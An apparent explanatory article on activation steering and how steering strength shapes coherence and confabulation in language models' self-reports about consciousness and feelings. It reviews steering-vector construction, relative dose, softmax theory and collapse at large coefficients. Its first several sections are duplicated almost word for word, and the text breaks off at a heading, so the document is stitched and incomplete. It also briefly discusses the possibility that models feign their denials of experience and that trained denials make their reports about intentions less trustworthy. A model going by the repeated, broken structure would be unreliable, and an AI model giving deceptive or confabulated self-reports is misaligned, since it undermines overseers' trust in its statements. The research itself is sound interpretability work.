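# How steering strength affects coherence and confabulation in language models' self-reports

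## What is a steering coefficient, and why turn it up when questioning a model about itself?

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. A researcher multiplies a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, by a single number, called the steering coefficient or steering strength, and adds the result to the model's internal numbers. A small coefficient may have no visible effect on the text, and a large enough one makes the model repeat a single word.

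Since about 2025, several research groups have steered models while asking them whether they are conscious, what they are thinking about, and how they feel. The answers depend heavily on the coefficient.

### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a result from it and adds that result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer and token are the activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Anything added at a middle layer therefore affects all the layers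 above it and, through them, the words the model writes next.

A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a length and a direction. Many researchers suppose that models store high-level concepts as directions in this space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. If that is roughly right, they can find the direction for a concept and shift the numbers along it.

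The usual way to find it is subtraction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate this with the concept of code safety. They run one set of safe prompts and one set of malicious prompts through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

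Whatever the two sets have in common mostly cancels out. To steer, they add a multiple of the vector to the activation h of each token:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the coefficient. Setting it to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value pushes the model away from the concept. Turner and colleagues computed the steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts when they introduced the method in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs a year later.

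Studies of self-report often use a variant of this method. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made vectors for ordinary words such as "bread" and "poetry" by asking the model to talk about each word, recording its activations just before it answered, and subtracting the average over 100 other words. He then added one of these vectors to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He calls this concept injection.

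Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and people label it by reading the texts in which it is most active. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses a dictionary of about 32,000 features for a small Qwen model. One feature is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active when the model writes things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". A researcher may want to turn this feature down and ask the question again.

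### Why anyone steers a model that is describing itself

A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, traits, goals or processing. Self-reports are easy to collect, and people who assess AI welfare or oversee AI systems for safety increasingly rely on them. But developers have trained many models in what to say about themselves.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked for the source of the standard denial in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The denial is almost absent from the huge body of text the models first trained on, but common in the small curated set of example dialogues used later, where somebody chose to include it. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured such denials in 115 models and worries more broadly that if training teaches a model to deny preferences it demonstrably shows, its statements about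 its intentions or capabilities also become harder to trust.

The case for steering is that the disclaimer is a trained habit that may hide what the model would otherwise report. Steering the model's activations might weaken this habit without suggesting an answer the way a leading prompt would.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious, while turning features linked to deception and roleplay up or down. The model said yes in 96% of trials when those features were suppressed and in 16% when they were amplified. If its claims of experience were an act, amplifying the features should have produced more of them. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be putting on an act when it denies being conscious.

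In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) proposed the related hypothesis that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. In their concept-injection experiments, removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B raised the share of injections that the model reported from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. This is decent evidence that training suppresses one narrow kind of report, because the experimenters knew on each trial whether they had injected a concept and could check the model's answer, which isn't possible for questions about consciousness.

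However, the same steering can create what the model then reports. In Lindsey's example, we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever drives it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the steering supplies the last word. The answer sounds like introspection, but the model need not have registered anything about its own state before producing the word.

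Berg and colleagues doubt that the steering simply switches off trained restraints, because the same steering produced no claims of experience under three control prompts and did not make the model noticeably more willing to write violent or toxic text. They concede that they cannot rule out a partial version of this explanation. The controls also show that the effect needs a particular prompt, which already invites inward-looking prose, and I think this supports their critics.

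## What is a steering coefficient, and why turn it up when questioning a model about itself?

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, without retraining it. A researcher multiplies a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, by a single number, called the steering coefficient or steering strength, and adds the result to the activations. A small coefficient may have no visible effect on the text, while a large enough one can make the model repeat a single word.

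Since about 2025, several research groups have steered models while asking them whether they are conscious, what they are thinking about, and how they feel right now. The answers depend heavily on the steering coefficient.

### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer and token are the activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Anything added at a middle layer therefore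 reaches all the later layers and can affect the words the model writes.

A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space, with a length and a direction. Many researchers suppose that models store high-level concepts as directions in this space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. If that is roughly right, one can find the direction for a concept and shift the numbers in that direction.

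The usual way to find it is subtraction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate this with the concept of code safety. They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

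Whatever the two sets have in common mostly cancels out. To steer, they add a multiple of the vector to the activation h of each token:

h ← h + αv

The steering coefficient is α. A value of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value pushes it away from the concept. In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed the steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. A year later, Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many prompts.

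Studies of self-report often use a variant. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made vectors for ordinary words such as "bread" and "poetry". He asked the model to talk about each word, recorded the activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. He then added one of these vectors while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He calls this concept injection.

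Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and people label it by reading the texts in which it is most active. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses a dictionary of about 32,000 features for a small Qwen model. One feature is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active when the model writes things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". A researcher might turn this feature down and ask the model the same question again.

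### Why anyone steers a model that is describing itself

A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, traits, goals or processing. Self-reports are easy to collect, and people who assess AI welfare or oversee AI systems for safety increasingly rely on them. But developers have trained many models in what to say about themselves.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked for the source of the standard denial of consciousness in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The denial is almost absent from the huge body of text on which the models first trained, but common in the small curated set of example dialogues used later, where somebody chose to put it. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured such denials in 115 models and worried more broadly that if training teaches a model to deny preferences it demonstrably shows,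 its statements about its intentions or capabilities also become harder to trust.

The case for steering is that the disclaimer is a trained habit that may hide what the model would otherwise have reported. Steering the activations might weaken that habit without suggesting an answer the way a leading prompt would.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious, while turning features linked to deception and roleplay up or down. The model said yes in 96% of trials with those features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. If the model were playing a role when it claimed experience, amplifying the roleplay features should have produced more of those claims. Berg and colleagues suggest that it may instead be playing a role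 when it denies experience.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) used concept injection to test a related hypothesis, that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B, the share of injections that the model reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. This is decent evidence that training suppresses one narrow kind of report, because the experimenters knew on each trial whether they had injected a concept. A model's answers about consciousness can't be checked in this way.

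But the same disturbance can create what the model then reports. In Lindsey's example, someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever drives it to say "love". The model naturally begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies "love". The answer sounds like introspection, but the model need not have registered anything about its own state before saying the word.

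Berg and colleagues doubt that the steering simply switches off trained restraints, because it produced no claims of experience under three control prompts and made little difference to how readily the model wrote violent or toxic text. They concede that they cannot rule out a partial effect of this kind. The controls show that the effect on claims of experience needs a particular prompt, but that prompt already invites inward-looking prose, and a model steered away from its stock denial has little else to write.

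Ferrara (2026) reports a more discouraging result in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Ferrara injected a direction for pain into Qwen2.5-7B, with and without an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that removes the trained "as an AI I do not feel" reply. Even without that reply, the model did not name the pain. Its answers drifted towards one non-emotional option in every condition, including runs with nothing injected. Removing the disclaimer changed the model's answers but did not make them more informative, so an answer does not become evidence just because the trained denial is gone. This fits Šekrst's conclusion that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation.

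### Coherent answers and true answers

A coherent answer is readable, on topic and free of loops or non-sequiturs. When the coefficient is too large, the model repeats itself, goes off topic or produces garbled text. Macar and colleagues call such output "brain damaged" and give their automated grader the example "violent crash violent violent violent", which is clearly not a report about anything.

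Confabulation, a fluent self-report whose content does not depend on the state it claims to describe, is harder to spot. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a clear case when they repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models. The models often reported an injected thought about an apple when they had been steered with the vector for a different word. These reports were well formed and answered the question, but they were false.

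A confabulation can be true. Lindsey requires a genuine report to be both accurate and grounded, where grounded means that the description would change if the internal state were different. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may say so only because training taught it the phrase. One answer can also mix genuine reporting with confabulation. When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly named an injected concept, it sometimes added that the thought felt "overly intense", but Lindsey counts only the detection and the naming as verified.

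A check for coherence therefore detects the collapsed answers but not the confabulated ones. Macar and colleagues warn that techniques for eliciting more introspection could produce self-reports that are more convincing but still unfaithful.

### Why a coefficient of 4 means little by itself

The coefficients in these papers look as though they sit on a common scale, and they do not.

| Study | Model | What the coefficient multiplies | Coefficients |
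|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Word vector | 2 and 4 work best, out of 1, 2, 4 and 8 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Word vector | 4 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Word vector | 3.5 to 6 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Word vector | 7 to 10 |
| Berg and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Feature, through a commercial interface | −0.6 to +0.6 |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Qwen3-1.7B | Feature direction of length 1 (activations about 1,577 long) | −1,000 to +1,000 |
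| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Gemma 2 2B | Feature direction of length 1 (activations about 772 long) | −400 to +400 |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Llama 3.1 8B | Feature direction of length 1 (activations about 35 long) | −10 to +10 |

The last three rows differ by a factor of 100, and most of that is an illusion. What matters is the relative dose, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation it joins:

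relative dose = |α| × ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

At the ends of their ranges, the three small models receive relative doses of about 0.63, 0.52 and 0.29, which are within a factor of about two of each other.

The vector's length matters just as much. A feature direction is usually scaled to length 1, while a difference of averages keeps whatever length the subtraction gives it. In the vision-language model in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations at the steered layers are 244 to 391 long and the steering vectors 33 to 59, so a coefficient of 1 gives a relative dose of about a seventh. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that raw lengths vary between behaviours even within a model, and rescaled all the vectors at a layer to a common length before comparing them.

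Ignoring this can produce findings that are not there. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of several sizes with the same raw coefficient and got what looked like a law: the bigger the model, the better it responds. But the fixed coefficient was displacing anywhere from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clean relation to size. Once they corrected for that, the trend went away. (Correcting either of two other measurement choices also removed it.)

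A worked example shows what a given dose does to an activation. Take one of length 840, typical of the tokens that Qwen3-1.7B writes in its answers, and add a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to it. Right angles are a fair assumption, since two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. By Pythagoras:

- new length = √(840² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,306
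- norm ratio (new length over old) = 1,306 / 840 ≈ 1.55
- cosine with the original = 840 / 1,306 ≈ 0.64

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a norm ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64 in the running model, very close to the calculated values. A cosine of 1 would mean that the activation's direction had not changed, and 0 that nothing of the old direction remained. At 0.64, the activation has turned by about 50 degrees.

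The same coefficient is a smaller relative dose over the prompt, where activations average 1,577 in length and adding 1,000 gives a norm ratio of only 1.18. So even when researchers report a relative dose, they need to state which tokens they used for the denominator. Ferrara, who used doses from 0.3 to 1.5, divides by the average activation length at the final token of a few task prompts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to each token's own activation, which keeps the relative dose constant across tokens.

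The choice of layer also affects the effective strength of steering, because activations differ in length from layer to layer, and it affects how the remaining layers can process the added vector. Lindsey got the best results about two thirds of the way through the model. Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 of 62. Wu and colleagues, who tested ordinary concept steering rather than self-report, found the best layer at around 80% of the depth.

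Finally, experiments differ in which tokens receive the vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add it at every token, including the formatting marks around the prompt. *CorrSteer* (2025) starts at the last token of the prompt and continues through the answer, and *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds it only at the last token at each step. For self-reports, this choice determines what the experiment tests. In the main runs, Ferrara adds the vector while the model reads and answers a task, but not at the tokens of the later report. In a second set of runs, the vector stays on through the question and the report, so it acts directly on the words the model uses to describe itself.

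## Why does steering first do little, then work, then break the output?

At small coefficients, steering changes each possible next token's score roughly in proportion to the coefficient. But as the coefficient grows, the probabilities the model computes from these scores barely change at first, then shift quickly, and finally concentrate on a few tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved results of this kind for a simplified language model, and also worked out what happens to a real one at very large coefficients.

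### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model replaces the stack of layers with one stored list of numbers, h, for each context it has seen. It multiplies h by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token. It then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

The training data are equally simple. The vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens, and each group stands for one concept. In the paper's example the groups are lower-case letters, upper-case letters and Greek letters, and every context contains letters from one group only. The proofs then need two assumptions:

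- A token is more likely after a context from its own group than after any other, and nothing else about the context matters. The letter "e" is likelier after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".
- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words. They leave out both complications to isolate the effect of the coefficient.

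The steering vector is the usual difference of averages between positive and negative contexts. Because the model is linear, adding α times this vector to h adds α times a fixed number to each token's logit. For a token z, that number is

M(z) = average log-probability of z in the positive contexts − average log-probability of z in the negative contexts

It is the slope of the token's logit against the coefficient. Tokens of the target concept have positive slopes, and all other tokens have slopes of zero or below. The steered probability of z is then its old probability, reweighted:

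p(z, α) = p(z) × exp(α M(z)) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens)

Most of the theory follows from this formula. Differentiating it gives

rate of change of p(z, α) = p(z, α) × (M(z) − average slope)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. So a token gains probability as long as its slope is above the average. But as the coefficient rises, probability moves towards the steeper tokens, which raises the average. Sooner or later the average overtakes every token except those with the very highest slope. An ordinary token therefore climbs to a single peak and then declines, while the steepest tokens keep rising and the least steep fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept always peak before tokens inside it, and some have passed their peak before the coefficient even reaches zero.

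### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose someone asks a model whether it has feelings, and only three next tokens are possible. "No" has a logit of 2 and a slope of 0. "Yes" has a logit of 0 and a slope of 1. A word for the steered concept has a logit of −4 and a slope of 2. At coefficient α the three logits are 2, α and 2α − 4, which gives these probabilities:

| Coefficient | "No" | "Yes" | Concept word |
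|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .879 | .119 | .002 |
| 1 | .721 | .265 | .013 |
| 2 | .468 | .468 | .063 |
| 3 | .212 | .576 | .212 |
| 4 | .063 | .468 | .468 |
| 6 | .002 | .119 | .879 |

At a coefficient of 1, the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled and that of the concept word has risen sixfold. But a researcher who always takes the most likely token will get "No" until the coefficient reaches 2, and someone who samples 20 answers at a coefficient of 1 has about a three in four chance of never seeing the concept word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly point out that counts of how often a concept appears in sampled text can look flat while the underlying probabilities are already changing. Weak steering that seems to have no effect may have one that is too small to show up in a few samples but that reading the logits directly would reveal.

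The probability of "Yes" peaks at a coefficient of 3, where the average slope has risen to 1, the slope of "Yes". After that the concept word displaces it. "Yes" leads in the middle of the range because its slope lies between the other two, and nothing in the calculation concerns feelings. A vector for a quite different concept could produce the same table if it happened to favour "Yes" slightly over "No". A researcher who ran only the middle of the range would still conclude that steering had made the model admit to feelings.

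### Why the content changes before the text breaks

The probability that the next token expresses the target concept is the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens in that concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this sum follows an S-curve as the steering coefficient rises. Their proof uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it does not. As the coefficient rises, the concept's log-odds grow at a rate equal to the average slope inside the concept minus the average slope outside it. A constant difference would produce the standard logistic S. The difference varies, which stretches the S in places, but it stays positive, so the curve always rises.

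Meanwhile the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Near a coefficient of zero, the loss rises by about

½ × (variance of the slopes) × α²

with the variance averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest loss it can reach, so a small step in any direction costs almost nothing.

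In the three-token example the variance is 0.112, so the loss grows by roughly 0.056α². A coefficient of 0.1 adds about one percentage point to the probability of "Yes" and 0.0006 to the loss. Doubling the coefficient doubles the gain in probability but quadruples the added loss. This is the simplest explanation of why some steering strengths change what a model writes without obviously making the writing worse.

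Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and math. The single peaks and the U-shaped loss appeared in all the models, though early-layer steering often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept. The S-curve appeared less reliably, and they describe that prediction as "more often true than false". When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, for example, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. Much of the early rise occurred because the model that graded the answers classified words like "cold" and "sad" as evil.

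Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for self-reports in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a series of statements and asked whether each was something it would say, while steering it towards personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. Over a moderate range, the log-odds of the answer that fitted the persona changed linearly with the steering coefficient, so its probability followed an S-curve. A general push towards "Yes" can't explain this, because for half the statements the fitting answer was "No".

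They also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, all in keeping with the persona. The examples and the steering simply added together:

log-odds = starting bias + a × coefficient + evidence from the prompt

With a few fitted constants, this formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers at coefficients left out of the fitting. Because the conversation and the steering both contribute to the log-odds, a coefficient that doesn't change the answer in one conversation can change it in another. In the three-token example, the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are α − 2, so the answer flips when α passes 2. A leading conversation that added 1.5 to the log-odds would lower that threshold to 0.5. Bigelow and colleagues found that the linear relationship fails at large coefficients, and that steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

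### What remains at very large coefficients

In the simplified model, a large enough coefficient puts all the probability on the steepest tokens. A real transformer behaves a little differently because it normalises its activations. It rescales the activation to a standard length, keeping only its direction, before each layer reads the residual stream and again before the model computes its logits.

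Suppose a researcher adds αv to every token at some middle layer. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the vector is still there at the top:

final activation = h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the activation before steering and R(α) is everything the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input first, so the size of what it adds has a ceiling, however large α becomes. Now divide the whole sum by α, which makes no difference to its direction. The terms h/α and R(α)/α shrink towards zero, and only v is left:

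normalise(h + αv + R(α)) → normalise(v)

The logits are a fixed matrix times this normalised activation, so they approach values that depend only on the steering vector. The prompt could influence the answer only through h and R(α), and neither contributes any longer, so the model gives the same probabilities whether or not the question was about its feelings. The loss stops rising for the same reason. The model also tends to repeat itself, because each new token comes from the same distribution as the last.

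Activations approach this limit fairly quickly. If the added vector is at right angles to the rest of the final activation and g times as long, the cosine between the sum and the steering vector is g/√(1 + g²). That is 0.71 when g is 1, 0.95 when g is 3, and 0.995 when g is 10.

In the limit of strong steering, a self-report carries no information about the model's state before steering. In the three-token example, a second model state could have the first two logits swapped, so that "Yes" starts at 2 and "No" at 0. Without steering, the two states are easy to tell apart, because the model answers "Yes" 12% of the time in the first and 88% in the second. At a coefficient of 10, the model produces the concept word more than 98% of the time in both states, so a researcher would need a great many samples to tell them apart.

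The answers can still look apt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards joy with a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". A model steered this strongly would give a fitting answer if asked how it feels, but it would give the same answer if asked for the capital of France, so the answer is evidence about which vector the researcher added.

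The proof requires the vector to be present at every token. In Ferrara's main runs, steering stops before the report begins, so the vector is not added to the report's tokens and affects them only through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The limit therefore doesn't cover the main runs, though it does cover those in which the vector stays on.

### Is collapse only a matter of pushing too far?

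A popular explanation of collapse is that steering moves activations out of the region the model encountered in training, so the later layers receive inputs they never learned to handle. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this explanation into a formula in *Why Steering Works*. For each prompt, they wrote two matched answers, one expressing the target concept and one opposing it. The ratio of the answers' probabilities measures the model's preference for the concept. The answers' combined probability measures what they call utility, the model's tendency to write a valid answer of either kind.

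As they raised the coefficient on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the log-odds of preference first grew in a straight line, then bent, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero and declined in both directions. To explain both curves, Xu and colleagues suppose that normal activations lie on or near a thin surface, or manifold, within activation space. A validity factor D falls as steering carries an activation away from this surface:

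log-odds of preference = (slope × coefficient + starting value) × D + constant

log-odds of utility = starting value × D + constant

For small coefficients, D is close to 1, which gives the straight line. For larger ones, the falling D outweighs the growing coefficient. The formulas fit the measurements well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers once both signs of the coefficient are included, and a formula that flexible will fit most smooth curves. Xu and colleagues assume the surface exists and do not measure any activation's distance from it.

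*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides more direct support. The experiments use questions such as which day falls four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line from one concept to another produced outputs far from anything the model gives naturally. Steering along a curved surface fitted to the model's own activations produced smooth, orderly changes, so the effect of steering depends on the path as well as the distance.

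Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the role of distance by comparing three interventions on Qwen3-1.7B that changed the activations' length and direction by almost the same amount. The first suppressed three features together, which the researchers label philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder. The second suppressed the philosophy feature alone, and the third added 50 matched random directions. The six prompts were three introspective questions and three practical requests, for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a tyre.

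| Intervention | Norm ratio | Cosine with original | Outputs with placeholder text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features suppressed together | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy feature suppressed alone | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

Placeholder text keeps the outline of an answer but loses its contents. With the three features suppressed, one soup recipe was headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". On the recipe prompt alone, placeholder text appeared in 4 of 12 outputs with joint suppression and 2 of 400 with random directions. Most of those 400 outputs still gave a recognisable recipe.

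Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether suppressing any three meaningful features would produce placeholder text. They tried five other sets of three, matched for total length, and found none in 360 outputs. However, between 8% and 54% of these sets' outputs were degenerate by a standard test for loops and very short answers, compared with 4% for the original three. Random directions also damaged the output, cutting the variety of words to about two thirds of its normal level, which the standard test does not detect.

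The placeholder counts are small, and the detector is biased toward finding failures under joint suppression because it searches for strings like "Vc. 100+", the kind of garbled text that condition produced. The repeat on Gemma 2 2B avoided this bias by using the general test, and its result is stronger. Amplifying three features together made 58.3% of the answers to practical requests degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same length.

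Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that the steering direction determines how much damage a given steering strength does, and what kind. Their conclusion that the loss of coherence depends on the pattern of directions and not on magnitude is overstated, because the same features do little harm at low coefficients.

A calculation suggests why steering in a random direction disrupts the model less. Qwen3-1.7B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so a random vector of length 1,000 typically has a component of only about 1,000/√2,048, or 22, along any particular feature. Joint suppression moves the activation by more than 500 along each of three features that the model uses. The total displacement is about the same, but much more of it is along directions that the later layers are likely to respond to.

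This experiment rules out the crude version of the out-of-distribution account, in which only the size of the push matters, but a weaker version could still be true. Norm ratio and cosine measure how far an activation has moved from where it started, whereas Xu and colleagues are concerned with how far it has moved from the surface of normal activations. Two moves of equal length can end at very different distances from that surface, and the experiment did not measure those distances.

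### Angle, length and the window for control

Adding a vector changes an activation's direction and usually increases its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated these two effects in seven models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. The classifiers did about as well when every activation was rescaled to length 1, but close to chance when they received only the length, which shows that the information about these concepts is in the direction.

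Activation length still affects how well the model writes. Aparin and Gaintseva turned every activation until its cosine with the steering vector was 0.7, then varied only the length. Compared with keeping the original length, making the activations 1.2 times as long lowered perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the strength of the steered concept. They suggest that when the length is fixed, a strong concept crowds out the other information the activation has to carry.

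An obvious repair, shrinking the activation back to its original length after adding the vector, made little difference when Aparin and Gaintseva tried it with ordinary fixed-coefficient steering. They tested only one layer per model and did not test self-reports. It is unclear why length matters so much when every token is turned to the same angle but so little with a fixed coefficient.

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) proposes a rule, developed for single neurons, for when steering can work at all. A neuron adds to the residual stream along one fixed direction, so turning it up is a form of steering. Liu's g is the relative dose. If the added vector is at right angles to the original activation, the cosine between the steered activation and the neuron's direction is again g/√(1 + g²). Measurements in six models matched this curve to two decimal places.

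Liu then marks the trigger, the point on the curve where the behaviour changes, and the ceiling, where the text collapses. Coherent control is possible only if the trigger comes before the ceiling. The clearest example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that affects arithmetic. Given a sum such as a + b, the model adds correctly until the cosine reaches about 0.3, then starts multiplying. Its answers begin to break down at about 0.75, and the ceiling is near 0.84. In relative doses, the switch comes at 0.31, the first breakdown at 1.13 and the ceiling at 1.55.

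When Liu dosed randomly chosen neurons, the text collapsed at average relative doses of 1.4 to 1.8 in seven models, but at only 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma, nearly all of the activation's length lies along a single dimension, so a modest addition overwhelms the small remainder, which the model uses for most of its computation. If a behaviour takes a relative dose of 0.45 to trigger, steering can produce it over a wide range of doses in the Llama model. In Gemma, the text collapses before the dose is high enough, so steering goes straight from doing little to breaking the output.

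Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition unless both points can be predicted in advance. The ceiling can be predicted roughly, with an average error of 0.14 in the cosine on 15 new neurons, but the trigger has to be estimated from similar behaviours. Predictions of whether a window existed were right for 11 of the 15 neurons, while always predicting a window would have been right for 10. Liu's scheme is therefore a useful way to describe a dose experiment but can't yet replace one. It also assumes that normalisation makes length irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with Aparin and Gaintseva's results. Normalisation removes the length from each layer's input, but the residual stream still carries it, and a longer activation reduces the relative effect of what later layers add.

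### What the theory leaves out

The theorems about peaks and S-curves apply to the simplified model. The large-coefficient limit applies to a real transformer, but only at steering strengths higher than anyone would use to interview a model. Most steered self-reports come from intermediate strengths, where later layers can amplify, cancel or redirect the added vector, and there is no theorem for predicting which of these will happen.

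The theory also treats a concept as a set of words. A count of joy-related tokens would be the same for "I feel joy" and "I do not feel joy", even though they are opposite self-reports.

Another assumption is that each token's slope is the same for every prompt. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence against this from Gemma 3 4B, using multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already likelier, even when that answer was wrong. If self-reports behave the same way, a vector meant to make a model more honest could instead strengthen whatever the model was already inclined to say about itself, including a trained denial.

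The theorems' largest omission is how steering's effects build up over time. They cover a single next token after a fixed context, but when a model writes an answer, each word it produces becomes part of the context for the next. One odd word caused by steering therefore makes further odd words more likely. Steering earlier tokens also changes their keys and values, which are numbers the transformer stores and uses at every later step. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that small changes can build up across layers and steps in this way until the model is oversteered.

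Bigelow and colleagues' additive formula gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose that without steering, each sentence of an answer has a probability of about 5% (log-odds of −3) of slipping into the steered voice. Steering adds 1 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 12%. Suppose also that each sentence already written in that voice adds another 1. The probability is then 27% after one such sentence, 50% after two, and 73% after three. The steering coefficient stays the same throughout, and a one-word answer would have given little sign of the problem.

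Liu found that the length of the answer matters, though not always in the same direction. For a neuron that switches the model from English to Chinese, the dose needed fell as the model wrote more. The arithmetic neuron had no visible effect at any dose until the model had written a minimum number of tokens. A coefficient chosen by testing "Yes" or "No" answers may therefore be too strong or too weak for a paragraph in which the model describes how it feels.

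## What do measured dose-response curves look like?

A dose-response curve plots some property of a model's answers against the steering coefficient. Researchers give a model the same prompts at several coefficients and score the answers. Most published curves measure ordinary behaviour, such as political opinions, personality or the mood of a news summary. They share a general shape, but the coefficients at which they rise and fall vary greatly.

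### The "sweet spot"

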